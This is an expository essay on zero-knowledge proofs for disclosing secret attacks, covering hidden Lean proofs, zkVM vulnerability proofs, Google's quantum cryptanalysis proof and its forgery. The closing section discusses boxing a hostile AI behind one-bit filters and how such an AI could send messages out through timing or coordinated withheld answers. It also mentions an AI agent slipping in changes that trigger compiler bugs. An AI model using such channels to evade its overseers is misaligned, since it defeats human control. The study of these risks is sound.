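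The limit L is necessary because without it the search for a proof has no end, and the computation being checked has no fixed size. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau, 1988) mentions an upper limit on length as perhaps the only clue the verifier gets about the hidden proof. It is usually a poor clue, as the rapid shortening of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. A prover can also set L well above the true length, though this takes more computation.

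### Proofs that anyone can check later

A verifier who has been through one of these conversations can't convince anyone else that the prover has a proof, because the verifier could have invented the transcript. This is the property Blum's title refers to, and it helps a mathematician who is worried about losing credit. It also makes it harder to warn the public about a cipher, since every bank and hospital would have to question the prover separately.

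In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested replacing the verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash function applied to the commitments. The prover can't choose a challenge and work backwards from it, because no one can predict the challenge until the commitments exist. The proof becomes a single file that anyone can check at any time. The method's security depends on the hash function behaving like a source of random numbers, and most practical systems rely on that assumption.

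Attackers have unlimited time to study a permanent file, so for dangerous proofs it matters which of the two kinds of commitment distinguished by Brassard and colleagues is used. One kind gives the verifier an unconditional guarantee against cheating, but someone with enough computing power could open the commitments years later and read the secret. The other hides the secret unconditionally, but a prover who can break the underlying cryptography can cheat.

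For an attack on a cipher that will stay in use for decades, hiding the secret unconditionally seems the better choice. To fool a live verifier, a cheating prover has to break the proof's cryptography during the conversation, but a prover who produces a file has no such time limit. This is a problem if the hidden result is itself an attack on cryptography, because someone who could break elliptic curves might be able to forge a proof in a system whose soundness depends on them, and so understate the resources the attack needs.

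### Hidden Lean proofs

For decades, Blum's result was mainly theoretical, because a real formal proof would have become an unmanageably large network. Modern systems express a computation as a long list of equations, which cryptographers call a circuit, and prove that the prover knows values that satisfy all of them. Such a proof is called a zk-SNARK if it is non-interactive and stays short even when the computation is long.

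Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University built the first such system for Lean, called zkPi, and presented it in 2024. It converts Lean's checking rules into a circuit, so the prover can show that a proof of a public theorem passes the checker while keeping the proof private. In tests, it handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, each within four and a half minutes. The researchers write that the proofs it produces are short enough to fit in the margin of a book. According to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, the NSA gave the zkPi paper its annual prize for cybersecurity research.

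zkPi omits several important features of Lean, and its designers had to build the circuit by hand, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *microLean and macroLean*, a project for a course at MIT. They tried two other approaches. For microLean, they wrote a small proof checker in a language designed for zero-knowledge proofs. For macroLean, they ran an existing checker for all of Lean, with few changes, inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine called SP1. This is a simulated computer that produces a proof that it ran a given program correctly.

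Wang and colleagues tested both on three very simple theorems, the hardest being that n + m = m + n.

| Method | Time to generate | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | – | 1.2–2.6 ms | 3–61 KB |
| microLean, proof hidden | 3–67 s | 0.6–0.9 s | 3.1–3.5 MB |
| macroLean, proof not hidden | 12–120 s | 0.06–0.15 s | 2.7–5.6 MB |
| macroLean, proof hidden | 15–19 min | 0.3 s | 4 KB |

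MicroLean was faster than MacroLean, but it can't use ordinary Lean proofs, and it failed on the irrationality of √2. MacroLean accepts all of Lean, and the only obstacle Wang and colleagues met to using it on larger theorems was its slowness. Checking its hidden proofs took roughly 100 to 240 times as long as checking the originals. The main benefit was therefore secrecy, though for two of the three theorems the hidden proof was also much smaller than the original.

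Most of the 15 to 19 minutes went on a final step that hides the proof and compresses it to 4 KB, and this step takes about as long for a large theorem as for a small one. Running the checker inside the virtual machine does take longer for larger theorems. On the three theorems, this took between 10,000 and 46,000 times as long as checking the proof in the ordinary way. At the same ratio, macroLean would need between three weeks and three months for Alpöge's proof, which the faster of the two ordinary checkers accepted in about three minutes. This estimate is rough, because the ratio comes from tiny theorems and the machines were different, but it suggests that hiding even a gigantic formal proof is possible, though slow.

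The final step may also get faster. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from Succinct, the company that makes SP1. Succinct reports that VEIL makes one family of proof systems zero-knowledge and increases the prover's work by only about 3%. Its security argument is thirty pages long, and the company had Claude formalise the main theorems in Lean. If macroLean could use VEIL, hiding a proof would take seconds instead of a quarter of an hour. The file would probably still be several megabytes long, because the present final step also does the compression.

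A more radical idea is to replace the step-by-step checker with algebra. Prunescu (2026), in *Proof verification by polynomial fingerprinting*, represents each formula as a small table of polynomials, so that each logical step becomes an algebraic one. The verifier substitutes random numbers for the variables and follows the arithmetic through to the conclusion. If the result equals the value computed directly from the theorem, the proof is almost certainly correct, since two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Zero-knowledge systems handle this kind of arithmetic well, but Prunescu gives no timings for a version that hides the proof.

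All of these systems are only as reliable as their encoding of the checker. *Formally Verifying Noir Zero Knowledge Programs with NAVe* (Antonino and Jain, 2026) uses the calculation of 1/x to explain a common mistake. Encoding every step of the calculation takes 379 equations, but it takes only two to let the prover find the answer by any means and then check that multiplying it by x gives 1. If the programmer forgets to include that check, the program still gives honest users the right answer, but a dishonest prover can submit any number.

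A similar mistake in a hidden Lean checker could let someone prove a false theorem, and nobody could discover this by reading the proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this danger for microLean and mention that outsiders have already exploited such bugs in a system used to certify a real attack. macroLean uses an established checker, which leaves less new code that could contain mistakes.

### Hidden proofs about programs

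Engineers often check a program with an automatic solver instead of writing a proof by hand. They construct a logical formula that can be made true exactly when the program can fail, and the solver determines whether any input makes it true. If one does, that input is a witness, and efficient zero-knowledge protocols have long existed for showing that somebody knows a witness. If none does, the program is safe, but the prover has to rule out every possible input.

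*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, by Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, deals with this harder case. A solver can justify the answer "no such input" with a chain of simple deductions that ends in a contradiction. For instance, it can deduce "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Luo and colleagues' protocol shows that every deduction in a secret chain is valid, and reveals only the chain's dimensions. They tried it on formulas from standard tests of program correctness, including some about Linux drivers. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the approach to formulas that combine this kind of logic with other theories, such as arithmetic, which makes real programs easier to describe.

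In these protocols the formula is public and only the proof is secret, but a company may want to hide its program too. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a company to prove that a secret system meets a public specification, such as "a device requesting a connection never waits forever". The company first publishes a commitment to the system, so that it can't substitute a safer one for the check.

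It also publishes a certificate, which assigns a whole number to each state the system could be in. The number must never rise, and it must fall whenever the system takes a step that counts against the specification, such as another moment of waiting. A whole number can't fall forever, so the waiting must end. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the numbers meet these conditions under the secret system's rules.

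Berrang and colleagues built two versions. One lists every state. Its proofs are tiny, but the prover's work grows with the square of the number of states, and it could handle only about 3,600. The other describes the system by a set of linear rules. On a model of DHCP, the protocol that gives devices their network addresses, it generated a proof for about two million states in 25 minutes, and checking took three minutes. A model with 3,600 states took just as long, because the time depends on the number of conditions to prove, which was 2,847 in both cases. The prover ran out of memory on a small scheduling program that produced more than 38,000 conditions.

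### What the statement gives away

Verifiers can't be convinced of a statement they haven't seen, so a zero-knowledge proof never hides the statement itself. In Antonino and Jain's example, the prover keeps x secret and publishes 1/x. Anyone can recover x by taking the reciprocal again, so the statement discloses the entire secret even though the proof discloses nothing. Berrang and colleagues warn that, in an extreme case, their public specification or certificate could similarly determine the secret system. They leave it to the user to choose safe specifications and certificates, and call this an open problem.

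Technical details published with the statement can also reveal something about the proof. MacroLean publishes the number of definitions and theorems in the input file, which gives a rough idea of the proof's size. It also publishes a hash of the file. Wang and colleagues don't mention adding random text before hashing, so anyone who reconstructed the exact file could use the hash to confirm it, just as people could check guesses against Hoskinson's hash of the title of Anthropic's paper. The risk is real for a very short proof, though remote for a long one.

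The choice of statement to prove matters most when the secret is an algorithm. Suppose a researcher has found a fast way to factor and has a formal proof that it works. If the theorem is "this program factors every 2,048-bit RSA number within a billion billion steps", the program is part of the theorem, so anyone who reads the theorem has the program. A zero-knowledge proof would hide only the explanation of why the program works, which attackers don't need in order to use it.

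The researcher could instead prove that "some circuit of at most a billion billion gates factors every 2,048-bit RSA number". A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of elementary steps, called gates. The theorem doesn't identify the circuit, so the circuit and the argument that it works can both stay hidden. As with any formal proof, verifiers still have to read the theorem and the definitions behind it, including what counts as a gate.

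Small changes of wording can make such a theorem worthless. "Some small circuit outputs the factors of this particular key" is true of every key, because a circuit can have the factors built in. The statement has to cover all keys, or keys that somebody else picks after the prover has committed to a circuit. A prover could also have a non-constructive proof that a suitable circuit exists, without having the circuit itself. To show that they have one, provers can publish a commitment to their circuit and prove that the committed circuit works.

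Even a well-chosen statement reveals to attackers that the circuit exists and gives them a size to aim for. A prover worried about this can state a looser limit, such as a thousand times the true number of gates. But defenders would then overestimate the number of gates the attack needs by the same factor, giving them the false safety margin that Babbush and colleagues wanted to prevent.

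## Hidden proofs in practice

Long before zero-knowledge proofs existed, people could show that they had a method by sharing its results. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest by solving thirty problems that came down to cubic equations, and he kept his technique secret. The same approach can work for an attack, as long as the results are harmless.

### A forgery that had already expired

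When a browser opens a secure website, it first receives a web certificate, a small file in which a company called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. These certificates are unrelated to the ones that support proofs. The authority signs only the file's hash. In 2004, researchers showed that they could produce pairs of files with the same hash under MD5, a widely used hash function, but some authorities were still using MD5 four years later.

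Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) demonstrated the consequences in *MD5 considered harmful today* by buying an ordinary web certificate from a commercial authority after preparing a second one with the same MD5 hash. The authority's signature was therefore valid for both. The second certificate let its holders act as an authority themselves and vouch for a fake copy of any website, including a bank's. They used a cluster of more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and spent $657 on certificates.

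The researchers published the signed parts of both files. Anyone could run MD5 on both and get the same value, then run another hash function to confirm that the files differed. The researchers held back the critical details of their improved method for computing such pairs until March 2009, about ten weeks later, to give the authorities time to stop using MD5.

The forged certificate was dangerous in itself and would have been very hard for browsers to revoke. Sotirov and colleagues therefore dated it to August 2004, so that any browser would reject it as expired unless the computer's clock was more than four years slow. They also kept secret the private key needed to use the certificate, and even someone who stole the key would have gained almost nothing.

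According to Stevens, all the affected authorities moved away from MD5 within hours of the presentation, after four years of published warnings had failed to persuade them. The basic technique had been public since May 2007, so the secrecy protected only the researchers' improvements to it.

Few attacks can be made safe in this way. The natural way to demonstrate a software flaw is to show an input that triggers it, and nobody can backdate such an input. Google could not have shown any output from its attack on elliptic curves, because no existing quantum computer could run it. In both cases the prover needs to convince people without revealing the evidence.

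### Turning a program run into a statement

Most work on hidden proofs of software flaws came from SIEVE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes the aim of letting a researcher convince a software maker that a flaw exists without showing where it is. In *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), the security company Trail of Bits announced four years of work towards this aim with the cryptographer Matthew Green.

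The programme held its first demonstrations after a year. A team led by the company Galois took about eight minutes to convince another party that GRIT, a program that converts images for the Game Boy Advance, contained a known memory flaw. The Trail of Bits team modelled the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices, and proved, without revealing how, that it could open a smart lock that used one. DARPA reports that the team's statements ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes and took between 23 and 256 seconds to verify on a desktop computer.

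Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, explain how to do this for much larger programs. The prover and the verifier start with the same public program and translate it into instructions for a simple imaginary processor. The prover then runs it on the secret input that triggers the flaw and records the processor's state after every step. This record is the witness. The public statement is that somebody has a record, of at most a stated number of steps, that meets three conditions:

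- each state follows from the one before it by the processor's rules;
- every read from memory returns the value last written to that address;
- the flaw occurs during the run.

The system sorts all the reads and writes by address and then by time, so it needs to check each one only against its neighbour. This avoids a slow search of the whole record for the last write before each read.

The third condition is harder to express. A typical memory flaw makes a program read or write outside the block of memory it has reserved. If the stray access lands in another reserved block, the access looks valid. Cheesecloth therefore lets the prover choose where each block goes, so that the access lands somewhere clearly forbidden. A dishonest prover could overlap two blocks to create a flaw that the program doesn't have, so the statement also requires the layout to be legal.

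Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in 2014, needed a different treatment. Without causing a crash, an attacker could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might hold other people's passwords and keys. Most tools for finding leaks mark any data that might depend on a secret, but a verifier needs to know that a leak occurred. Cuéllar and colleagues labelled a password with the connection it arrived on, and proved that the program sent data with that label out on another connection. If processing makes the data's origin uncertain, the label changes to "unknown" and no longer counts as evidence. As a result, the method misses some leaks but doesn't report false ones.

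These were the costs on a machine with 128 processor cores:

| Program | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | about 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg (video software) | about 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

An ordinary processor runs 1.3 million steps in about a millisecond. The OpenSSL run originally had 25 million steps, but most did not depend on the secret input, so both parties could run them openly beforehand. The protocol also requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages live, so each new verifier would need another 37 hours.

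The proofs have since become faster. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that the GRIT proof took 17 minutes in October 2020 and 1 minute 33 seconds in March 2024, an elevenfold speedup. By the end of SIEVE, the company had also found uses unrelated to attacks. With General Electric, it proved properties of a hardware design without revealing the design, and with Cybernetica, it built a system that lets Estonian drivers prove they qualify for an electric-car subsidy without handing over their travel history.

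The statement being proved is still the weak point for secrecy. It discloses a limit on the length of the run, and in the Heartbleed case it also disclosed which types of instruction carried the leaked data. The FFmpeg statement concerned a program that called the video decoder, so its readers would have known which part of FFmpeg to search. That hint was modest in 2023, but it is more useful now that AI agents can search a named component with little effort. Cuéllar and colleagues say the field needs a formal way to measure how much a statement reveals.

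A Cheesecloth proof can also show less than a software maker wants to know. The FFmpeg proof shows that, in a simulated environment, a certain input makes the program write outside its memory. It doesn't show whether an attacker could use this to take over a real computer, which often determines how urgently the maker should act.

All three flaws were already public, and the makers of the affected products had fixed them years earlier. The authors could therefore test whether the technique worked, but not whether a maker would respond to a proof of a flaw it had never seen. Babbush and colleagues write that earlier research in this area appears to have used only known flaws, whereas they use their own proof to disclose a new attack.

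### Google's proof, step by step

Google's team wanted outsiders to be able to check the size of the quantum circuits it had withheld. The two measures that matter most are the number of qubits, which is the memory the attack needs, and the number of Toffoli gates, which largely determines how long the attack takes. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and it takes a lot of resources to run on a quantum computer that corrects its own errors.

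An ordinary computer can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but it can simulate the part that makes up most of this attack, which adds two points on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Although the quantum computer performs the addition on a vast number of inputs at once, for any one input the circuit does arithmetic with a definite answer. An ordinary computer can run the circuit on that input and check the answer.

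Babbush and colleagues built their proof on this fact:

1. They wrote a checking program, published its source code, and ran it inside SP1, the zero-knowledge virtual machine that macroLean also uses.
2. The program receives the secret circuit as a private input, computes its hash and makes the hash public. The hash serves as a commitment to the circuit.
3. The program feeds the circuit into another hash function and uses the output as random numbers to generate 9,024 test inputs.
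4. It simulates the circuit on all the test inputs and stops if any answer is wrong. As it goes, it counts the qubits and gates.
5. It compares the counts with public limits. One circuit had to stay within 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other within 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million. Both had a limit of 17 million operations in total.
6. SP1 proves that the program completed all of this, then compresses the result into a short proof that hides the circuit.

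If Google had chosen the test inputs, it could have picked ones on which a faulty circuit happened to work. Because the inputs come from the circuit itself, any change to the circuit produces an entirely new set. Fiat and Shamir used the same idea to replace a verifier's questions.

Suppose a circuit gives wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs. It passes one random test with probability below 0.99, and all 9,024 with probability below 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. A live examiner would need far fewer tests, since 460 would expose such a circuit about 99 times in 100. But a cheat working in private could make a trivial change to the circuit, get a fresh set of tests and try again, as often as they liked. The chance of passing therefore has to be so small that no feasible number of attempts would help.

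The proof does not rule out that the circuit fails on up to 1% of inputs. This hardly matters to an attacker, because a 1% error rate in the addition makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

The statement reveals that the addition uses ordinary reversible logic and that the attack handles many additions together using precomputed tables. Babbush and colleagues do not think this helps an attacker, because recent published designs do the same. They also acknowledge that the final compression in step 6 relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer able to carry out their attack could one day forge their proof.

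### From one addition to the whole attack

The paper's introduction describes a proof about circuits for breaking an elliptic-curve key, but the exact statement in the appendix covers only a single addition. Babbush and colleagues work out the resources needed for the whole attack by ordinary calculation.

Standard techniques reduce the attack on a 256-bit key to 28 additions. Each addition also needs 3 × 2^16 = 196,608 Toffoli gates to look up precomputed points. The circuit with fewer qubits therefore needs 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) gates, or about 81 million. The other needs 28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608), or about 64 million. Both circuits need 16 more qubits to control the additions, for totals of 1,191 and 1,441. The published figures are slightly higher, at 90 million gates with 1,200 qubits or 70 million with 1,450.

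Any reader can repeat this arithmetic, and specialists already know the techniques behind it. The further estimates depend on machines that nobody has built.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A circuit within the limits adds two points correctly on at least 99% of inputs | The zero-knowledge proof |
| The whole attack needs at most 90 million Toffoli gates with 1,200 qubits, or 70 million with 1,450 | A published formula and standard techniques |
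| Fewer than 500,000 physical qubits are enough | Assumptions about hardware and error correction |
| The machine finds a key about nine minutes after it receives the public key | Assumptions about the machine's speed, and preparation in advance |

The qubits in the proof are logical qubits, and a real machine would have to build each one from hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits assumes that one operation in a thousand fails and that only neighbouring qubits are connected. The estimate of nine minutes assumes that the control system reacts in 10 microseconds. At that speed, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes, including a 50% allowance for delays, but the machine can do half of the work before it receives the key, which leaves about nine minutes.

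These assumptions are reasonable, and the team states them openly, but the proof does not support them. Even if every number in the paper is right, Google has therefore not proved that a quantum computer could steal bitcoins in nine minutes.

### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits released a proof of its own. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the three sets of limits:

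| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Google's original verification code accepted the new proof, but the company behind the proof had made no advance in quantum computing. Its circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates, more than either of Google's circuits, and no quantum computer could have run it as written.

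The researcher had exploited two kinds of mistake in Google's checking program. The program didn't check that its secret input was well formed, so certain malformed operations ran without adding to the gate count. It also didn't enforce the basic rule that operations in a quantum circuit must be reversible, so the researcher could build much of the arithmetic as on an ordinary computer, which is far easier. Trail of Bits presumes that Google left out some of the safety checks to save time, since a check that runs millions of times adds a lot of computation to a zero-knowledge proof.

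SP1 and the cryptography behind it correctly established that Google's program had run to the end on some secret input and had reported certain numbers. Readers concluded that somebody had a quantum circuit of the reported size, but that follows only if the program rejects everything that is not such a circuit.

Specialists could easily tell that a claim of zero Toffoli gates was a joke. But the researcher could have made the program report any number, and a claim such as 1.9 million would have looked like a small, believable improvement. Nothing in the proof would have distinguished that false claim from a genuine one.

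Google corrected the program, and on 15 April Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper with a note about the flaw. The circuits did not change, and Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims are unaffected. But for about two weeks, the published proof did not rule out a bluff. People who believed the numbers during that time were in effect relying on the team's reputation, as they would have without a proof.

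Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had released its simulator with thorough instructions. Google kept the circuit secret, like a key, and made the checking program public, like a cipher's design, which applies Kerckhoffs's principle in a new setting. If the checking program had been secret, it would have had the same flaws, but fewer people could have found them.

If Google had published the circuits, as its team used to do, any specialist could have counted the gates. Trail of Bits concludes that with a zero-knowledge proof, people rely less on the opinions of scientific experts and more on programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. They also have to rely on the wording of the statement, because the forged proof was valid but the statement it proved turned out to mean very little.

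Some precautions help with one of these but not others. Running the same checking program on a second virtual machine would protect against a fault in SP1, but the forgery would probably have worked on both machines because it exploited the program's reversibility mistake. A second checking program, written independently from a precise definition of a quantum circuit, would have been much more likely to reject it.

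The published hashes give some protection against a dishonest prover. If Google ever releases the circuits, anyone can recompute the hashes and count the gates directly, which would expose a false claim. This deters only provers who expect to publish one day. Trail of Bits argues that a proof can show people how urgently they need to fix something, but that it does not replace the benefits of eventually disclosing the details.

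### How common such faults are

Google's checking program was new, and few people had examined it. The software underneath it serves many projects and has had much more scrutiny, but in 2026 researchers reported serious faults in it too.

A zero-knowledge virtual machine represents each processor instruction by a set of equations. If the equations are too strict, an honest prover can't complete a proof and will soon notice. If they are too loose, as in the example of 1/x with its missing check, only a dishonest prover will get a wrong result accepted, so testers have to find the error by trying to prove wrong results.

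*Arguzz* (2025) did this automatically, by introducing faults into the record of a run and checking whether the system still accepted it. It tested six virtual machines and found eleven bugs in three of them. One bug, in a system that auditors had already examined, earned a $50,000 reward.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, aimed their tests at unusual cases such as division by zero, where the equations are most likely to be wrong. They tested six leading virtual machines, including SP1, and found 14 new bugs, all of which the developers have fixed. On a set of 37 known bugs, 28 of them due to loose equations, the earlier tool detected only five, while theirs detected 25 and missed about a third.

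The compiler, which translates a program's source code into processor instructions, is a less obvious risk. The virtual machine proves that the translated program ran correctly, so an error in translation can produce a valid proof about a program that behaves differently from the source code. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) collected 88 known errors of this kind and found that 48 could cause wrong outputs on SP1.

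This seldom happens by accident. Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with faulty and corrected compilers, which gave 552 pairs. In 447 of them the compiled programs were identical, and the rest behaved the same on every input the researchers tried. Deliberate abuse was easier. In 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project, an AI agent wrote changes that looked like routine improvements and were correct as source code but triggered a known compiler error. The program produced wrong output in only four of these cases and failed on valid input in the others.

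The attacker in that study has to get a change past a project's maintainers. Someone who announces a secret attack is often in a stronger position, because they write the checking program themselves, as Google did. Tan and colleagues point out that neither reviewing the source code nor formally proving it correct would catch the problem, since the source code is correct. A cautious verifier would need to know which compiler the prover used and which errors that compiler contained.

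Other faults have turned up in the code around the virtual machine. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a bug their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, one of the six machines. Programs that used the library for a certain cryptographic check would have accepted false results. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* reports a flaw, corrected in October 2026, in one of SP1's verifiers. The flaw affected two of SP1's intermediate proof formats, but not the compressed format that Google published.

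Cryptocurrencies offer the clearest evidence that such faults matter, because a forged proof can be used to steal money. In September 2026 the payment system Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. Its developers had written their own equations correctly, according to Tan and colleagues, but the underlying proof system had a bug.

Zcash, a currency that hides the amounts people send, is a more worrying case. One day after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, a security researcher used the model to find that one of Zcash's rules was loose enough to let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. The rule had been in force for four years, and leading cryptographers had missed the mistake. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* reports that past abuse seems unlikely, but that nobody can rule it out cryptographically, because the system hides the records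 that would show it. A forged proof about a secret attack would be just as hard to detect afterwards, unless the prover revealed what the proof had hidden.

Automatic tools catch only some of these mistakes. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, ran six tools on 70 real bugs. Together, the tools detected 32 of them (46%) when the researchers isolated the faulty code. On whole projects, as an auditor would encounter them, the tools detected 11 of 56 bugs (20%). The study used programs in Circom, a specialised language for writing the equations by hand, so its percentages may not apply to virtual machines. Formal proofs of correctness could eventually give much stronger assurance, but Kolozyan and colleagues found that they so far cover only isolated parts of the virtual machines.

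None of this research estimates the probability that a particular published proof is unsound. Bug counts reflect how hard people looked, and many of the bugs would be difficult to use to forge a proof of any specific claim. AI models are also helping to remove bugs, though a forger could use the same models to find the ones that remain.

How much this matters depends on who the prover is. Google had named researchers, a long record of published work and a lot to lose, so readers had reasons besides the proof to believe its figures. An anonymous person who announced an attack on a widely used cipher would have only the proof. It would probably deserve serious attention, but a single proof from recently written code would be weak grounds for an expensive decision until other people had tried to forge one like it.

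## Sealed checkers and vetted reviewers

A zero-knowledge proof is worth making only when the verifier must not see the original proof and has no reason to trust the prover's own check, as when an AI company tells a bank about a secret attack. The company doesn't need one to check the proof for itself, because the original appears on its own computers. It can run an ordinary proof checker on the file, have a program report only "valid" or "invalid", and then lock the file away or delete it before anyone reads it. For a proof as long as Alpöge's, this takes minutes, whereas hiding the proof with macroLean might take weeks or months. People outside the company would still have to trust it to report the result honestly.

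### An untrusted prover behind a filter

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an arrangement of this kind in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. The post deals with a program that might be dangerous even to run. The operator runs it under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the program's output is encrypted too. A checker, which also works on the encrypted data, tests whether the output meets a fixed standard. The operator first decrypts only the checker's answer, which is a single bit, and decrypts the output only if that answer is yes.

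Christiano's example required the output to be a provably safe AI. One commenter doubted that people could ever verify this for a system designed by a hostile superintelligence. Someone replied that checking the proof might be easy, and that the hard part might be defining "safe" in a formal language at all. Mathematical theorems mostly avoid this problem because mathematicians already know how to state them formally.

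Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) applies the idea to theorems. Christiano imagines a brilliant, hostile genie in a bottle, whose owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Letting every valid proof through would be unsafe, because a valid proof can still contain a message that manipulates its reader. A filter therefore reports only whether the genie has supplied a valid proof. The owner frees the genie if it has and destroys it if it hasn't.

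The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes so that the genie can't send information through timing. If it reported as soon as it received a proof, a genie able to choose any of the 600 seconds could send about nine extra bits.

Christiano worried about what an AI might hide in a proof. A proof that breaks a cipher is dangerous even if its author is honest. The one-bit filter guards against both dangers. But Christiano also wanted to obtain the proof itself, and proposed extracting it through many yes-or-no questions.

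### Rebuilding a secret from yes-or-no answers

Suppose a checker answers only yes or no to questions about the number 91. A composite number always has a factor above 1 and no larger than its square root, which for 91 is about 9.5, so the candidates are the numbers from 2 to 9. Asked whether 91 has a factor from 2 to 5, the checker answers no, which leaves 6, 7, 8 and 9. Asked about 2 to 7, it answers yes, which leaves 6 and 7. Asked about 2 to 6, it answers no. The factor must be 7, although the checker never printed it.

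The smaller prime in a 2,048-bit RSA key is below 2^1024, so the same halving finds it in at most 1,024 questions. The checker could verify every answer, because the prover would support a "yes" with a factor in the range and a "no" with the complete factorisation and Pratt certificates that the factors are prime. Even a limit of 1,000 questions would not protect the key. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 how to compute the whole prime from roughly the first half of its bits, so an attacker could stop after about 512 questions.

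The argument works for any statement with a quickly checkable certificate. A computer stores the certificate as a string of zeros and ones. Once the attacker knows its length, they ask whether any valid certificate of that length begins with 0. If not, it must begin with 1. They then find the second digit the same way, and continue to the end. A certificate can prove each "yes" as it proves the original statement, so the checker works without modification. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns the search for an object into a series of decisions about whether one exists. A one-megabyte formal proof would take about eight million questions.

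Christiano deliberately used the reduction, asking each question of a new genie, to get a proof that no genie had chosen. He also sketched a shortcut that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. Half of the questions find the proof's length, and the rest find how many random conditions to impose so that only one proof satisfies them all. The filter can then release the last genie's full answer, because the genie has no choice about what to write.

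None of this helps if an ordinary correct solution is itself destructive, as Christiano acknowledged. If the solution is an attack on a cipher, asking the questions would reconstruct the attack that the filter was meant to hold back.

Christiano later withdrew the scheme, writing that it "doesn't work at all" and referring readers to comments by Wei Dai and a user called cousin_it. A genie can get a "yes" only by supplying a valid proof, but it can always get a "no" by withholding a proof it has found. Christiano had assumed that each genie would care more about its own survival than about what later genies might achieve. Commenters objected that genies that reason alike could coordinate without communicating. Each would withhold the short, harmless proofs, so that the first proof the filter accepted contained a hidden message.

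An operator can still rely on a "yes" from a sound checker, but a "no" shows only that the model did not supply a proof. A model that can control when it fails can use its failures to send a message, one bit at a time.

A small number of yes-or-no answers can give away only a limited amount. An attacker without access to the checker could guess k answers and get them all right once in 2^k attempts on average, so seeing the real answers can raise the chance that a given attack succeeds by a factor of at most 2^k. Ten answers can raise it at most about a thousandfold, which hardly matters if the chance was one in 2^100. But this limit doesn't cover the extra searching that a single "yes" about a famous cipher may prompt.

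How much a user learns depends on which questions they ask as well as how many. The answer to "Does some circuit of at most a billion billion gates factor every 2,048-bit RSA number?" reveals very little about the circuit. By repeating the question with different limits, a user could find the size of the smallest circuit the model has in about 60 questions, without identifying a single gate. Adding "and whose first gate acts on bits 3 and 8" to the question would begin to reveal the circuit itself.

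An operator can reduce the risk by fixing the list of questions before the model starts work. The operator should also count answers across all users, because users could otherwise split the questions among themselves. The count should include error messages, since "step 212 fails" conveys much more than one bit.

### What the operator has to control

Someone has to read the theorem even if the proof is never read, because a checker will accept a correct proof of a theorem that doesn't mean what its title suggests. Green warns in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that AI models are even better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones.

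The operator can test a complete attack directly, using a program that generates a fresh key, runs the model's attack on it without displaying the code, and reports whether the recovered key can sign a message. This would have worked for HAWK-256, but not for the full-sized versions of HAWK or the AES result, because nobody can run those attacks.

The checker also has to reject every invalid proof, including any that a capable model designed to exploit a bug. One of Christiano's commenters argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter for mathematics impossible. Others replied that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, while checking a given proof is a simple mechanical task.

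Ordinary programming mistakes are a more practical worry. A participant in the discussion estimated that very good code has about one error in 10,000 lines, which is a reason to keep the checker short. The operator can also run a second, independently written checker, as people did for the Riemann proof. These precautions matter more when the proof is sealed, because no reader will notice anything odd in it.

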